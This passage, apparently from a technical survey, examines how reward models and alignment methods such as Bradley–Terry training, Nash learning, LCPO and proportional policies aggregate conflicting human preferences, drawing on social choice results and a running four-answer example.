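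In the other half of the proof, we construct a reward function when there is no cycle. Some response must then beat all the others. If every response lost to another, we could keep moving from a response to one that beats it, and because there are finitely many responses, we would eventually return to an earlier one and complete a cycle. We give the response that beats all the others the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, assigning a lower score each time.

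In the running example, B beats everything else, A and C tie, and both beat D. There is no cycle, and the tie is harmless because either order of A and C is acceptable. The Bradley–Terry scores already match the direction of every majority, but they get the sizes wrong.

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of populations had a cycle among three responses when the shares of the six possible rankings were random. The chance grows quickly with more responses. Suppose three annotators each rank the responses at random. Any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18. Dividing n responses into separate triples gives n/3 independent chances, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^(n/3). This lower bound is 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. For larger panels, the probability also approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows.

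Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so the researchers also consider the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight, and each annotator ranks the responses by drawing them one at a time with chances proportional to their weights. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle again becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But the guarantee weakens rapidly as annotators are added. With 101 annotators, the guaranteed probability that three particular responses form a cycle is below 10⁻⁷⁸, even if their weights are equal.

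A larger problem with using these estimates as evidence about conflicting groups is that the Luce model contains no groups. All annotators draw their rankings from the same distribution. In a very large panel, the share that prefers y to z is close to y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so the majority prefers whichever response has the higher weight. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding annotators therefore makes cycles disappear. The cycles in this model come from small panels and from responses of nearly equal quality. Groups with opposed values can produce cycles, as the population above does, but the estimates do not measure how often this happens.

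A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them. No reward function can represent every majority preference in this example, but many rank the fourth response highest, and that is almost all that a policy tuned with a weak penalty requires.

### Representation and rationalizability

Real reward models don't treat every response as a separate option. They turn the text into a list of numbers, or embedding, and compute the score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must have the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this affects the disagreement that the model has to reconcile. (They cite Liu and colleagues as showing that cycles become more likely with more annotators, but the result concerns more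 responses.)

They compare the loss of a reward model with the lowest loss that any predictor of the pooled choices could achieve, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss measures the error from treating different responses as the same. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities and their averages over responses with the same embedding. The agreement cost measures how far those averaged probabilities are from any that a single set of scores can produce. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the averaged probabilities and the model's predictions.

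In the running example, suppose the embedding cannot distinguish A from C. Averaged over A and C, 70% of people prefer B to them, and 75% prefer them to D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares imply that 88% prefer B to D, which is close to the actual 90%. A single set of scores therefore fits the averages well, but it gives A and C the same score even though A beats D by only 60% to 40% and C beats D by 90% to 10%.

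If the embedding does distinguish A from C, the scores have to fit more comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's results against A and C imply that 73% of people prefer A to C, but people are evenly split between the two. The majorities form no cycle, but the results are still inconsistent because Bradley–Terry scores have to match the size of each majority as well as its direction.

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost. As the embedding becomes finer, the bound on the embedding loss falls and the bound on the agreement cost rises. They extend the analysis to direct preference optimization. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

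A finer embedding that keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one can reproduce all of its scores, so its best possible total loss cannot be higher. In the paper's three-response example, where two-thirds majorities form a cycle, the coarse and fine embeddings have the same total loss, but it is divided differently between the two parts. The intermediate minimum in the experiments presumably comes from imperfect fitting or limited data.

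The lower bound also doesn't apply to some ordinary reward models. It holds only if each majority the model predicts is no larger than the corresponding majority in the data, as averaged by the embedding. In the running example, the best Bradley–Terry fit doesn't meet this condition, because it predicts a 72% majority for B over A when the real majority is 60%.

The rest of the trade-off is still useful for thinking about groups. If an embedding doesn't separate the answers people disagree about, the data look more consistent. A low agreement cost may therefore mean only that the model doesn't represent the conflict.

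### The MaxMin-RLHF result

In their 2024 paper introducing MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues presented an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse groups with one reward function. The running example shows the basic difficulty. Only 20% of young people prefer B to A, but all old people do. One pair of scores gives the same prediction for both groups, so that prediction must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them. If we separate young urban people, who all prefer A, from everyone else, the error is at least 50 points for one of the two groups.

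This shows that one reward function cannot describe each group's preferences when the groups disagree, though it may still describe the population as a whole. Even a correct description of each group would not settle what the model should answer. MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward functions and tunes the policy to raise the expected reward of the worst-off group. If each step in a person's ranking has the same value, this method also chooses B for everyone in the running example, because B is nobody's third or last choice. This rule is contestable too, because it ignores the groups' sizes and requires comparing rewards across groups.

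### Dropping the score: maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The main way to handle cycles is to stop reducing comparisons to scores. Developers can instead train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer each. Such a model can represent a cycle without contradiction, but developers then need another way to choose a policy because they have no score to maximize.

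A maximal lottery is one answer. Define the margin of y over z as

M(y, z) = P(y, z) − P(z, y)

One lottery's average margin against another is the average margin of a response drawn from the first over a response drawn from the second. A maximal lottery never has a negative average margin against any other lottery. At least one maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

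For X, Y and Z, the maximal lottery gives X 50% of the time, Y 40% and Z 10%. Y loses to X by 10 points and Z beats X by 40, so the lottery's average margin against X is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = 0. Its average margins against Y and Z are also zero.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies. Developers train a policy to produce responses that people prefer to those of an opponent, usually a version of the same model that improves along with it. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Halpern and colleagues note that, for a single prompt and without a drift penalty, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery.

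In the running example, the method makes almost no difference. B beats A by 20 points, C by 60 and D by 80. A lottery that gives A, C and D with probabilities a, c and d has an average margin of −(20a + 60c + 80d) points against a policy that always answers B. This is negative unless all three probabilities are zero, so the only maximal lottery always gives B. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that when preferences have no ties, the equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

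A drift penalty again preserves some variety. If the starting model gives all four answers equal probability and the penalty is 0.1 times the divergence, the equilibrium gives B about 70% of the time, A 22%, C 6% and D 2%. With a penalty of 0.01, B gets more than 99.9%. (These penalties are not comparable with λ above, since they are weighed against shares of preference instead of scores.)

The methods do differ in other populations, as the table shows. The third column assumes that the drift penalty is too weak to matter.

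| Population | First choices | Bradley–Terry training and tuning | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | A 40%, B 30%, C 20%, D 10% | B | B |
| Five annotators | E 40%, G 60% | E | G |
| Majority cycle | X 30%, Y 45%, Z 25% | Y | X 50%, Y 40%, Z 10% |

With the five annotators, the maximal lottery follows the majority for G, and the inferior copy of E does not affect it. In general, adding exact copies of an answer does not change the total probability that the answer and its copies receive. But Halpern and colleagues warn that even a slightly different copy can change a maximal lottery, so Nash learning does not completely solve the problem of near-duplicates.

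Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, because Condorcet winners become rare when there are many responses. In their models with n responses, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n for a large fixed panel. The reservation about cycles applies here too, since the annotators' rankings differ only by chance. Even when the equilibrium mixes several responses, their probabilities don't reflect how many people support them. X, the favourite of 30% of people, gets 50% of the answers, while Z, the favourite of 25%, gets 10%. Liu and colleagues also give an example of four responses in a single cycle where one gets no probability.

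Nash learning has a stronger welfare guarantee than Bradley–Terry training under some assumptions, but the guarantee applies to average utility, not to the utility of any particular group.

### Failures of a score and failures of majority rule

Some of these problems come from using a score. No reward function can represent a majority cycle, match all the pooled percentages when they are inconsistent with one another, or represent the preferences of each of several groups that disagree. A preference model avoids the first two problems, but it could solve the third only if it also took the chooser's group as an input.

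Sensitivity to copies comes from the Borda count, and developers can reduce it with better weights while keeping the score. The choice of E over G is also a problem of the Borda count. The majorities among the five annotators form no cycle, so a reward function could agree with all of them. That function would put G first, but Bradley–Terry training does not produce it.

The running example has a different problem. Everyone gets B because the rule gives all the probability to the response that wins every majority vote. A reward function can represent all of this population's majority preferences, and a maximal lottery, which needs no reward function, also gives everyone B. If 51% of people ranked one response first, a maximal lottery would always give that response, whatever the other 49% wanted and however many groups they belonged to. Replacing the reward model with a more expressive preference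 model would only make the results follow majority rule more closely.

A single reward function can produce a policy that gives each answer in proportion to its first-choice support. Suppose the starting model gives all four answers equal probability, λ is 1, and the scores are ln 4 for A, ln 3 for B, ln 2 for C and 0 for D. The tuned policy's probabilities are proportional to 4, 3, 2 and 1, so it gives A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Bradley–Terry training on the pooled comparisons will not produce these scores, because the scores rank A above B and 60% of people prefer B to A. A developer who wants proportional answers therefore has to change the training objective, whether or not the method uses a score.

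## Reward models built on a fixed set of features

A real reward model computes its scores from the text, so it can't raise one response's score without changing many others. As a result, it can rank response A below response B even when everyone prefers A.

### Scores as weighted sums

One way to build a reward model is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and train a new one in its place. The language model still supplies an embedding of each response y, whose d numbers are its features. The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

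r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

If the developers keep the features φ fixed and train only the weights θ, the reward is linear in the features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call the study of voting under this restriction linear social choice. They assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the features, with weights specific to that annotator. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) motivates this assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode many concepts as directions in their feature space. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features along with the weights, so the linear model is a simplification.

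Fixed features limit which rankings a reward model can produce. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a model that computes reward as a weighted sum of features can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, which gives two of the six possible orders.

The running example needs at least three features. With two, each answer is a point on a plane, and there are two main cases:

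- One answer lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. A weighted sum can never rank it first, but each of the four answers is somebody's favourite.
- The answers form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No weighted sum can then put both ends of one diagonal above both ends of the other. But young urban people put A and B above C and D, old rural people put B and C above A and D, and young rural people put B and D above A and C. This rules out all three ways of pairing the answers.

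Answers that lie on one line fail for similar reasons. With three features, any four answers that don't lie on one plane can be ranked in any order, and training gives them the same relative scores as before. Problems arise when there are many more answers than features, as there always are for a language model.

### How training can contradict everyone

Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods, including Bradley–Terry training, violates unanimity, Arrow's condition that the result must respect any preference everyone shares. The theorem covers any method that minimizes a sum of losses over the annotators' comparisons, provided that the loss is convex, never falls as the model disagrees more with a comparison, and is not at its minimum when two scores are equal. Strictly convex losses need only the last condition.

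In this small example, four answers to a question about raising children differ in strictness and clarity. Three quarters of annotators value each point of strictness at 2, and the rest value it at −2. Everyone values each point of clarity at 1. The last column gives the scores from Bradley–Terry training on all the annotators' comparisons.

| Answer | Strictness | Clarity | Value to majority | Value to minority | Fitted score |
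|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 20 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 1.65 |
| U | 10 | 10 | 30 | −10 | 1.00 |
| V | 9 | 13 | 31 | −5 | 0.97 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers V to U, but the model gives V the lower score. To rank V higher, the model's weight on clarity would have to be more than a third of its weight on strictness, but the fitted weight is only about a fifth.

The other five comparisons keep the weight on clarity low. In each of them, 75% of annotators choose the stricter answer, whichever one is clearer. A larger weight on clarity would raise U and V relative to both T and W, which would make the predictions for these five comparisons worse overall. The comparison between V and U pushes the weight up, but only weakly, because the two answers are so similar. The fitted model predicts that 49% of people prefer V to U.

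If everyone agreed with the majority, training could match every comparison by making the weights larger and larger in the right proportion. Because people disagree about strictness, large weights increase the training loss, which limits how far apart the model can set the scores. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares this limit to a budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

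This failure could not occur with independent scores, because a unanimously preferred response always has a higher Borda score. In this example, V's comparison shares sum to 2 and U's sum to 1.

Full agreement among hundreds of annotators is rare, but Halpern and colleagues argue that unanimity still matters because it is the strongest evidence of consensus annotators can give. Agreement is more likely among a few "voters", so *Enforcing Axioms* treats written principles as voters. If the principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, a response can get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

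### A Copeland rule for linear rewards

Bradley–Terry training also fails the requirement that, if the majority preferences form a ranking that some weights can produce, the reward model should produce that ranking. In the example, the majority ranking is T, V, U, W, which weights of 2 and 1 would produce.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training solves this problem, but it can still violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove this for every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote. In their example, one of nine responses beats each of the others by majority, but no weights on the features can rank it first, so the rule must rank some other response above it. For any such response, there is a set of rankings with the same majority results in which everyone prefers the majority winner to that response.

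Ge and colleagues' solution, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), therefore also uses information about unanimous preferences:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins.
2. Consider only weights that agree with every unanimous preference.
3. Of the responses that such weights can rank first, choose the one with the most wins.
4. Fill second place in the same way without changing first place, and continue down the ranking.

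In the example, T wins three contests, V two, U one and W none, so LCPO ranks them T, V, U, W. The rule satisfies unanimity and the majority requirement. It also ranks a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose. For m responses, LCPO requires solving on the order of m² small linear programs, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

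One weakness of LCPO is that two sets of annotators can each produce the same ranking, while combining them produces a different one. LCPO also requires the majority preference and any unanimous preference for every pair, which developers would have to estimate from far fewer comparisons.

It does nothing for minorities, because it follows the majority wherever the features allow. In the parenting example, it adopts the entire ranking of the 75%. In the running example with three features, it ranks B first, as Bradley–Terry training does.

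### More flexible models and better data

Reward models that depend on the features in a more complicated way can still violate unanimity. This is true of polynomials of any fixed degree, and *Enforcing Axioms* proves the same for neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. The authors expect it to hold for deeper networks and transformers too.

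In these proofs, a more flexible model requires a counterexample with more responses. For polynomials of degree k in two features, the counterexample has k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model can therefore handle any particular small example, but no model of fixed size works for every set of responses.

Changing the data is more promising. Suppose the feature differences between compared responses have equal lengths and point in every direction equally often. Linear training then satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared, as long as at least two annotators have different preferences. It can still violate the majority requirement. Developers can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. This alone puts V above U in the parenting example, but in general the directions have to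 be balanced too, which may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

### When linear scores can satisfy the axioms

LCPO assumes that every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and ask when a linear reward can meet the requirements at all. (They also note a mistake in one set of weights in Ge and colleagues' proof, which is easy to correct.)

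Their main possibility result applies when there are at most d + 1 responses, the responses' features are in general position, and the majority preferences form no cycle. Some weights can then satisfy every unanimous and majority preference. General position rules out coincidences such as three responses lying on a line.

For more responses, the paper gives an exact test of whether suitable weights exist. Each required preference defines a difference, which is the features of the more preferred response minus those of the less preferred one. Suitable weights exist unless some of these differences, multiplied by positive numbers, add up to zero. If they do, the corresponding score differences, multiplied by the same numbers, also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

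This is a particular problem for compromises. Suppose B's features in the running example are the average of those of A, C and D. B's score is then always the average of their scores, so it can never be the highest, even though B wins every majority vote. In the test, the differences B − A, B − C and B − D add up to zero.

Nasipuri and colleagues get around this by adding a separate correction, or slack, to each response's score:

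r(y) = θ · φ(y) + ε(y)

Here θ · φ(y) is the weighted sum from before. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which each required preference holds by at least a margin η, and it always has a solution. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority preferences to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. For m responses, the smallest total slack is at most about ηm²/4, and in some cases it is at least half of that.

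Developers cannot calculate the correction for a response that was not in the data. This is a serious limitation because a reward model must score new responses, which leaves only the weights useful after training. The paper therefore adds a second version that also penalizes the weights if, without the slack, they contradict the required preferences.

The researchers tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. Each trial used 500 questions, with five people ranking four statements on each. The weights alone reversed 1.39% of the required preferences, compared with 17.51% for linear Bradley–Terry training. For unanimous preferences, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. These rates are for the preferences the weights were fitted to, so they don't measure performance on new statements.

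### Impact space

The unanimity and majority requirements concern the ranking of responses, while Wojtowicz and colleagues use the linear model to study how a deployed model affects each person's welfare. In their setting, each query is a choice between two responses whose features differ by α, and a person with weights θₙ gains θₙ · α from getting the first response instead of the second. The deployed model has one set of weights θ and gives the first response with probability σ(α · θ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

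Compared with tossing a coin, the person's expected gain on this query is (θₙ · α)(σ(α · θ) − ½). The person's weights are the same for every query, so we can take them out of the average over queries:

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = E[α(σ(α · θ) − ½)]

The vector ψ(θ) is the model's impact. It has one number per feature and contains everything needed to calculate anyone's welfare. Impact space is the set of all impacts that some weights can achieve or come arbitrarily close to.

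If the model could choose any probability from 0 to 1 separately for each query, the possible impacts would form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. A model with one set of weights cannot produce every combination of probabilities, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve every impact in the interior of this polytope. If the features vary in every direction across queries, exactly one set of weights achieves each of these impacts.

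Total welfare is linear in the entries of ψ, so its maximum lies at a corner of the polytope. At that corner, the model always gives the response with the higher average utility. The reward model's weights would have to grow without limit to approach a corner.

Developers can add a minimum welfare level for a person or a group as another linear constraint. The solution then works as if the people who would fall below the minimum had extra weight in the total. This suits overlapping groups, since developers can set one minimum for young people, another for rural people and a third for people who are both. Minimums of zero can always be met together, because tossing a coin gives everyone zero welfare, but higher minimums may conflict.

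### One set of weights for a random dictatorship

A random dictatorship draws one person at random and answers as that person would like. It gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, because a false report can only make the outcome worse for them if they are drawn. Running it literally would require a separate model for each person.

The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the average of the impacts that each person would choose. Impact space is convex, so it contains this average. If the average is in the interior, one set of weights achieves it exactly, and everyone's expected welfare is the same as under the random dictatorship. If the average is on the boundary, the developers can choose weights that come as close to it as they like.

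Ordinary training can find these weights. If the queries in training and deployment have the same distribution, Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons has the same impact as answering each query as a randomly drawn annotator would. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, and each makes an equal share of the comparisons on every query, the result matches a random dictatorship. If their choices are noisy, they can gain influence by exaggerating their preferences.

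In the running example, suppose users ask the model to choose between two of the four answers, and all six pairs are equally common. The table shows how often the model chooses the first answer in each pair under a random dictatorship and under the fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

| Choice | Random dictatorship | One set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 40% | 28% |
| A or C | 50% | 47% |
| A or D | 60% | 75% |
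| B or C | 80% | 70% |
| B or D | 90% | 88% |
| C or D | 90% | 77% |

Across the three pairs, each answer appears equally often in both columns, apart from rounding. Each person's expected welfare is therefore the same in both columns, whatever utilities they assign to the answers.

### Equal welfare without equal shares

The individual choices differ a good deal, however. Young rural people's favourite comes up 25% of the time instead of 40% between D and A, and 23% instead of 10% between D and C. Equal impact allows a group's loss on one kind of question to offset its gain on another, so a group could get its preferred answer less often than its share of the population on questions about immigration and more often on questions about cooking. Usually no single set of weights can match the random dictatorship on every query, because there are many more queries than weights.

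The equivalence also applies only to choices between two responses. When all four answers are available, a random dictatorship chooses B 30% of the time, but the policies tuned on the fitted scores choose it 51% of the time at λ = 1 and almost always at λ = 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model tuned in the usual way will give each group's favourite answer a proportional share of the time.

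Even an exact random dictatorship can be bad for total welfare, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If a small group cares intensely about something and everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, the majority usually gets its way and the small group loses a lot. In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare.

### Tests on four kinds of decisions

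Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the framework on people's choices about which patient should get a kidney, where to send donated food, which language-model response is better, and whom a self-driving car should spare in trolley problems. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices. The table shows how much total welfare a random dictatorship loses compared with the best possible model. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice. The last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices the researchers held back.

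| Decision | Features | Welfare loss | Majority margin | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses are larger where people are more evenly divided. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed on how much each one mattered. In the other two datasets, many disagreed even on which features were good.

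The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The model that maximized total welfare, ordinary pooled training and the random dictatorship each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from meeting the minimums of a small number of people. In all four datasets, welfare varied least between people under the random dictatorship when choices were close to deterministic.

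The welfare figures depend on how the researchers estimated the strength of preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses more consistently appears to have stronger preferences, even if they are just more careful. The food data also came from only 19 people.

### What the linear assumption leaves out

A weighted sum treats each feature separately. It cannot represent someone who likes humour only in informal answers, or who prefers a moderate length to either extreme, unless the developers add features for this. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested one such addition, the square of every feature. It clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose to 89.1%. In the other datasets it mostly led to overfitting, because there were too few choices per person. If the true utilities included squares, using linear ones would have reduced total welfare by at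 most 4%.

This test cannot detect preferences about something the features omit. If two responses about rural life have the same features but only one is accurate, the estimate of rural people's welfare will be the same for both. The impact results also assume developers know which queries users will ask. If rural users ask different questions from the people in the data, a minimum that the model meets on that data may not protect them.

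## One policy that gives answers in proportion to the population

A random dictatorship gives the favourite answer of a randomly drawn person. In the running example, it answers A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. The result that ordinary training has the same effect on welfare as a random dictatorship applies only to choices between two answers. Developers who want the mix of answers to match the population need a method other than ordinary training, and pooled comparisons don't contain enough information for an exact match.

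### Shares that add up across groups

In a population of N people, each person has a 1/N chance of determining the answer. A group's share of the answers is the sum of its members' chances, which equals its share of the population. Young people get 50% (A's 40% and D's 10%), and urban people get 60%. The same sum works for young rural people, for everyone who is young or rural, and for groups that nobody has recorded. Quotas set on single attributes can leave an intersection with nothing, but proportionality for every intersection also gives it for every overlapping group. (If people from several groups share a favourite, each of them counts for an equal part of its probability.)

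The developers don't need to know anyone's group unless the annotator pool is skewed. If it is skewed, they can draw some people with a higher probability than others, for example by using the fair-share weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people still have no reason to misreport their preferences, even if they don't know the weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the preferences they report. But weights based on age or location give people a reason to misreport their age or location.

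Few other rules have this property. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) calls a rule strategy-proof if nobody can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever their utilities and whatever the others report. If there are at least three options, and a strategy-proof rule never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the rule must be a random dictatorship, though some people may have a higher chance of being picked than others. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) notes that the chances must be equal if the rule also treats everyone alike.

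Gibbard called drawing a ballot from a hat "unattractive" and did not recommend it. Another strategy-proof rule in the paper draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the running example, it would choose B half the time, A and C a quarter of the time each (if a coin toss settles their tie), and D never. This rule can choose an option that everyone likes less than some other option, because the better-liked option may not be drawn.

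### Populations that comparisons cannot tell apart

A random dictatorship needs to know people's favourites, while most alignment methods use only the share of people who prefer each response to each other one. Halpern and colleagues note that social choice theorists call such methods C2 rules. Kim and colleagues prove that no C2 rule can reproduce a random dictatorship, because populations with different favourites can produce exactly the same shares. The running example has such a counterpart:

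| Ranking | Running example | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 40% | 20% |
| A, C, B, D | – | 20% |
| B, C, A, D | – | 20% |
| B, C, D, A | 30% | 30% |
| C, B, A, D | 20% | – |
| D, B, A, C | 10% | 10% |

In the running example, young urban and old urban people rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and both put D last. Half of the young urban people therefore cancel out the old urban people in every comparison among A, B and C. Any other pair of opposite rankings would cancel out too, so in the second population these people have the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A instead. Every comparison has the same result as before, but C is no longer anybody's favourite. A random dictatorship would now answer A 40% of the time, B 50%, C never and D 10%.

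Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the two populations agree on all of them. Asking annotators to choose the best of four responses, as in the Community Alignment dataset, would help, because it shows their favourites among those four. When there are only two possible answers, a comparison already shows each person's favourite.

### An upper limit on each answer's support

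Kim and colleagues' method uses the comparisons to limit how many people could have each answer as their favourite. Someone who likes A best prefers it to every other answer, so A cannot have more supporters than it has votes in its worst comparison. A gets 40% against B, 50% against C and 60% against D, so at most 40% of people can like it best. In general, the limit u and the resulting policy π are

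u(y) = the smallest P(y, z) over all other answers z

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

In the running example, the limits add up to 1.3.

| Answer | Share who like it best | Limit u | Policy | Policy ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.4 | 31% | 0.77 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 46% | 1.54 |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 15% | 0.77 |
| D | 10% | 0.1 | 8% | 0.77 |

The lowest number in the last column is the policy's proportionality level, and a level of 1 means an exact match. The share w(y) of people who like y best is never more than u(y), so π(y)/w(y) is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits. Here the limits sum to 1.3, so the level is at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing anyone's favourite.

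The guarantee also covers overlapping groups, because it holds for each member. Young people get 38% of the answers instead of 50%, and urban people get 46% instead of 60%, so both groups get 77% of their share. Old people get 62% and rural people 54%, because both groups include the people who like B best.

B gets too much because the comparisons in the running example could also come from a population in which 60% of people like B best. In one such population, 10% of people rank the answers ABCD, 20% ACBD, 10% ADBC, 10% BACD, 10% BCAD and 40% BCDA. To guarantee each answer more than 77% of its right share in every population that fits the comparisons, a policy would have to give A more than 31%, B more than 46%, C more than 15.4% and D more than 7.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so no method that uses only these comparisons can guarantee more than 77%.

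Even so, the policy can get the order of two answers wrong. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of people like one answer best, 10% like another best, and 60% prefer the first to the second. But the first loses badly to a third answer, so its limit is only 0.3, while the second answer's limit is 0.4. The policy gives the second answer 31% and the first 23%.

The method is also sensitive to copies. If the running example includes an exact copy of B, people choose each version half the time, so both have a limit of 0.5. Together they get 59% of the probability, compared with 46% for B alone. An exact copy of D raises that answer's probability from 8% to 14%. A random dictatorship avoids this problem because the copies only divide the same supporters between them. As with Bradley–Terry training, this method's result depends on which responses the developers count as the same answer.

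### How weak the guarantee can get

Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee a proportionality level above 2/M for every population. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair of answers. Any policy must give some answer a probability of 1/M or less. But the comparisons are consistent with half of the population ranking that answer first and the other half ranking it last. The half that ranks it first would then get its preferred answer with probability at most 1/M.

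The method always achieves at least this level. The limits for any two answers add up to at most 1, because each is no larger than that answer's share in their direct comparison. The average limit is therefore at most ½, so all the limits add up to at most M/2.

The worst-case guarantee is 0.5 for four answers but 0.02 for 100. The guarantee is higher for populations with some agreement. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues gave 20 answers random scores and created 1,000 people's rankings by adding equally large random noise to the scores. The average guarantee was 0.34, compared with a worst case of 0.1.

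### A dial between proportionality and majority rule

B is the Condorcet winner in the running example. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always gives the Condorcet winner all of the probability, as maximal lotteries do. No such rule can guarantee any positive level of proportionality. For example, if 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the rule gives no probability to the answer the other 40% prefer. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that a Condorcet-consistent rule cannot be strategy-proof either.

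Developers can choose a compromise by adding a parameter β and making the policy proportional to u(y) · exp(β · u(y)). At β = 0, this is the original policy. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the answer with the highest limit. A Condorcet winner has the highest limit because it gets more than half of the votes in every comparison, and every other answer gets less than half against it. The table shows the effect in the running example.

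| β | A | B | C | D | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 46% | 15% | 8% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 29% | 53% | 12% | 5% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 19% | 77% | 3% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8% | 91% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.01 |

If a developer shifts the policy slightly towards majority rule, the smallest intersections of groups lose proportionally the most, because their favourite answers have the least support. At β = 5, young urban people see their favourite answer almost half as often as their numbers would justify, but for young rural people the figure is only a tenth.

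### How much a group can gain by lying

Under majority-based methods, a group can sometimes gain a lot by ranking a strong rival lower than its members really prefer. The majority cycle discussed earlier could have arisen this way if the 45% of people who rank the responses Y, Z, X really prefer X to Z and moved X to last place to hurt its chances.

| Method | If everyone is honest | After the false report |
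|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training and tuning | X | Y |
| Maximal lottery | X | X 50%, Y 40%, Z 10% |
| Kim and colleagues, β = 0 | X 44%, Y 36%, Z 20% | X 30%, Y 45%, Z 25% |
| Random dictatorship | X 30%, Y 45%, Z 25% | X 30%, Y 45%, Z 25% |

The first row assumes a weak drift penalty. Under Bradley–Terry training, the group goes from never getting Y to always getting it by lying. Under Kim and colleagues' method, lying raises Y by nine percentage points, to exactly its proportional share.

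Their theorem limits such gains. If a group of size w shares a favourite whose limit is u, it cannot raise that answer's probability above

u / (u + 1 − w)

The rest of the population still names its own favourites, so the limits of the other answers always add up to at least 1 − w. In the example, the bound is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55), or 45%, and the group reaches it.

The bound is never more than (1 + w)/2. This limit is weak for small groups, since it would allow 10% of the population to get its favourite answer 55% of the time. But if u and w are both at most ½, the bound is also at most ½, so a minority cannot make such an answer the majority of the output.

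### Tests on films and a language model

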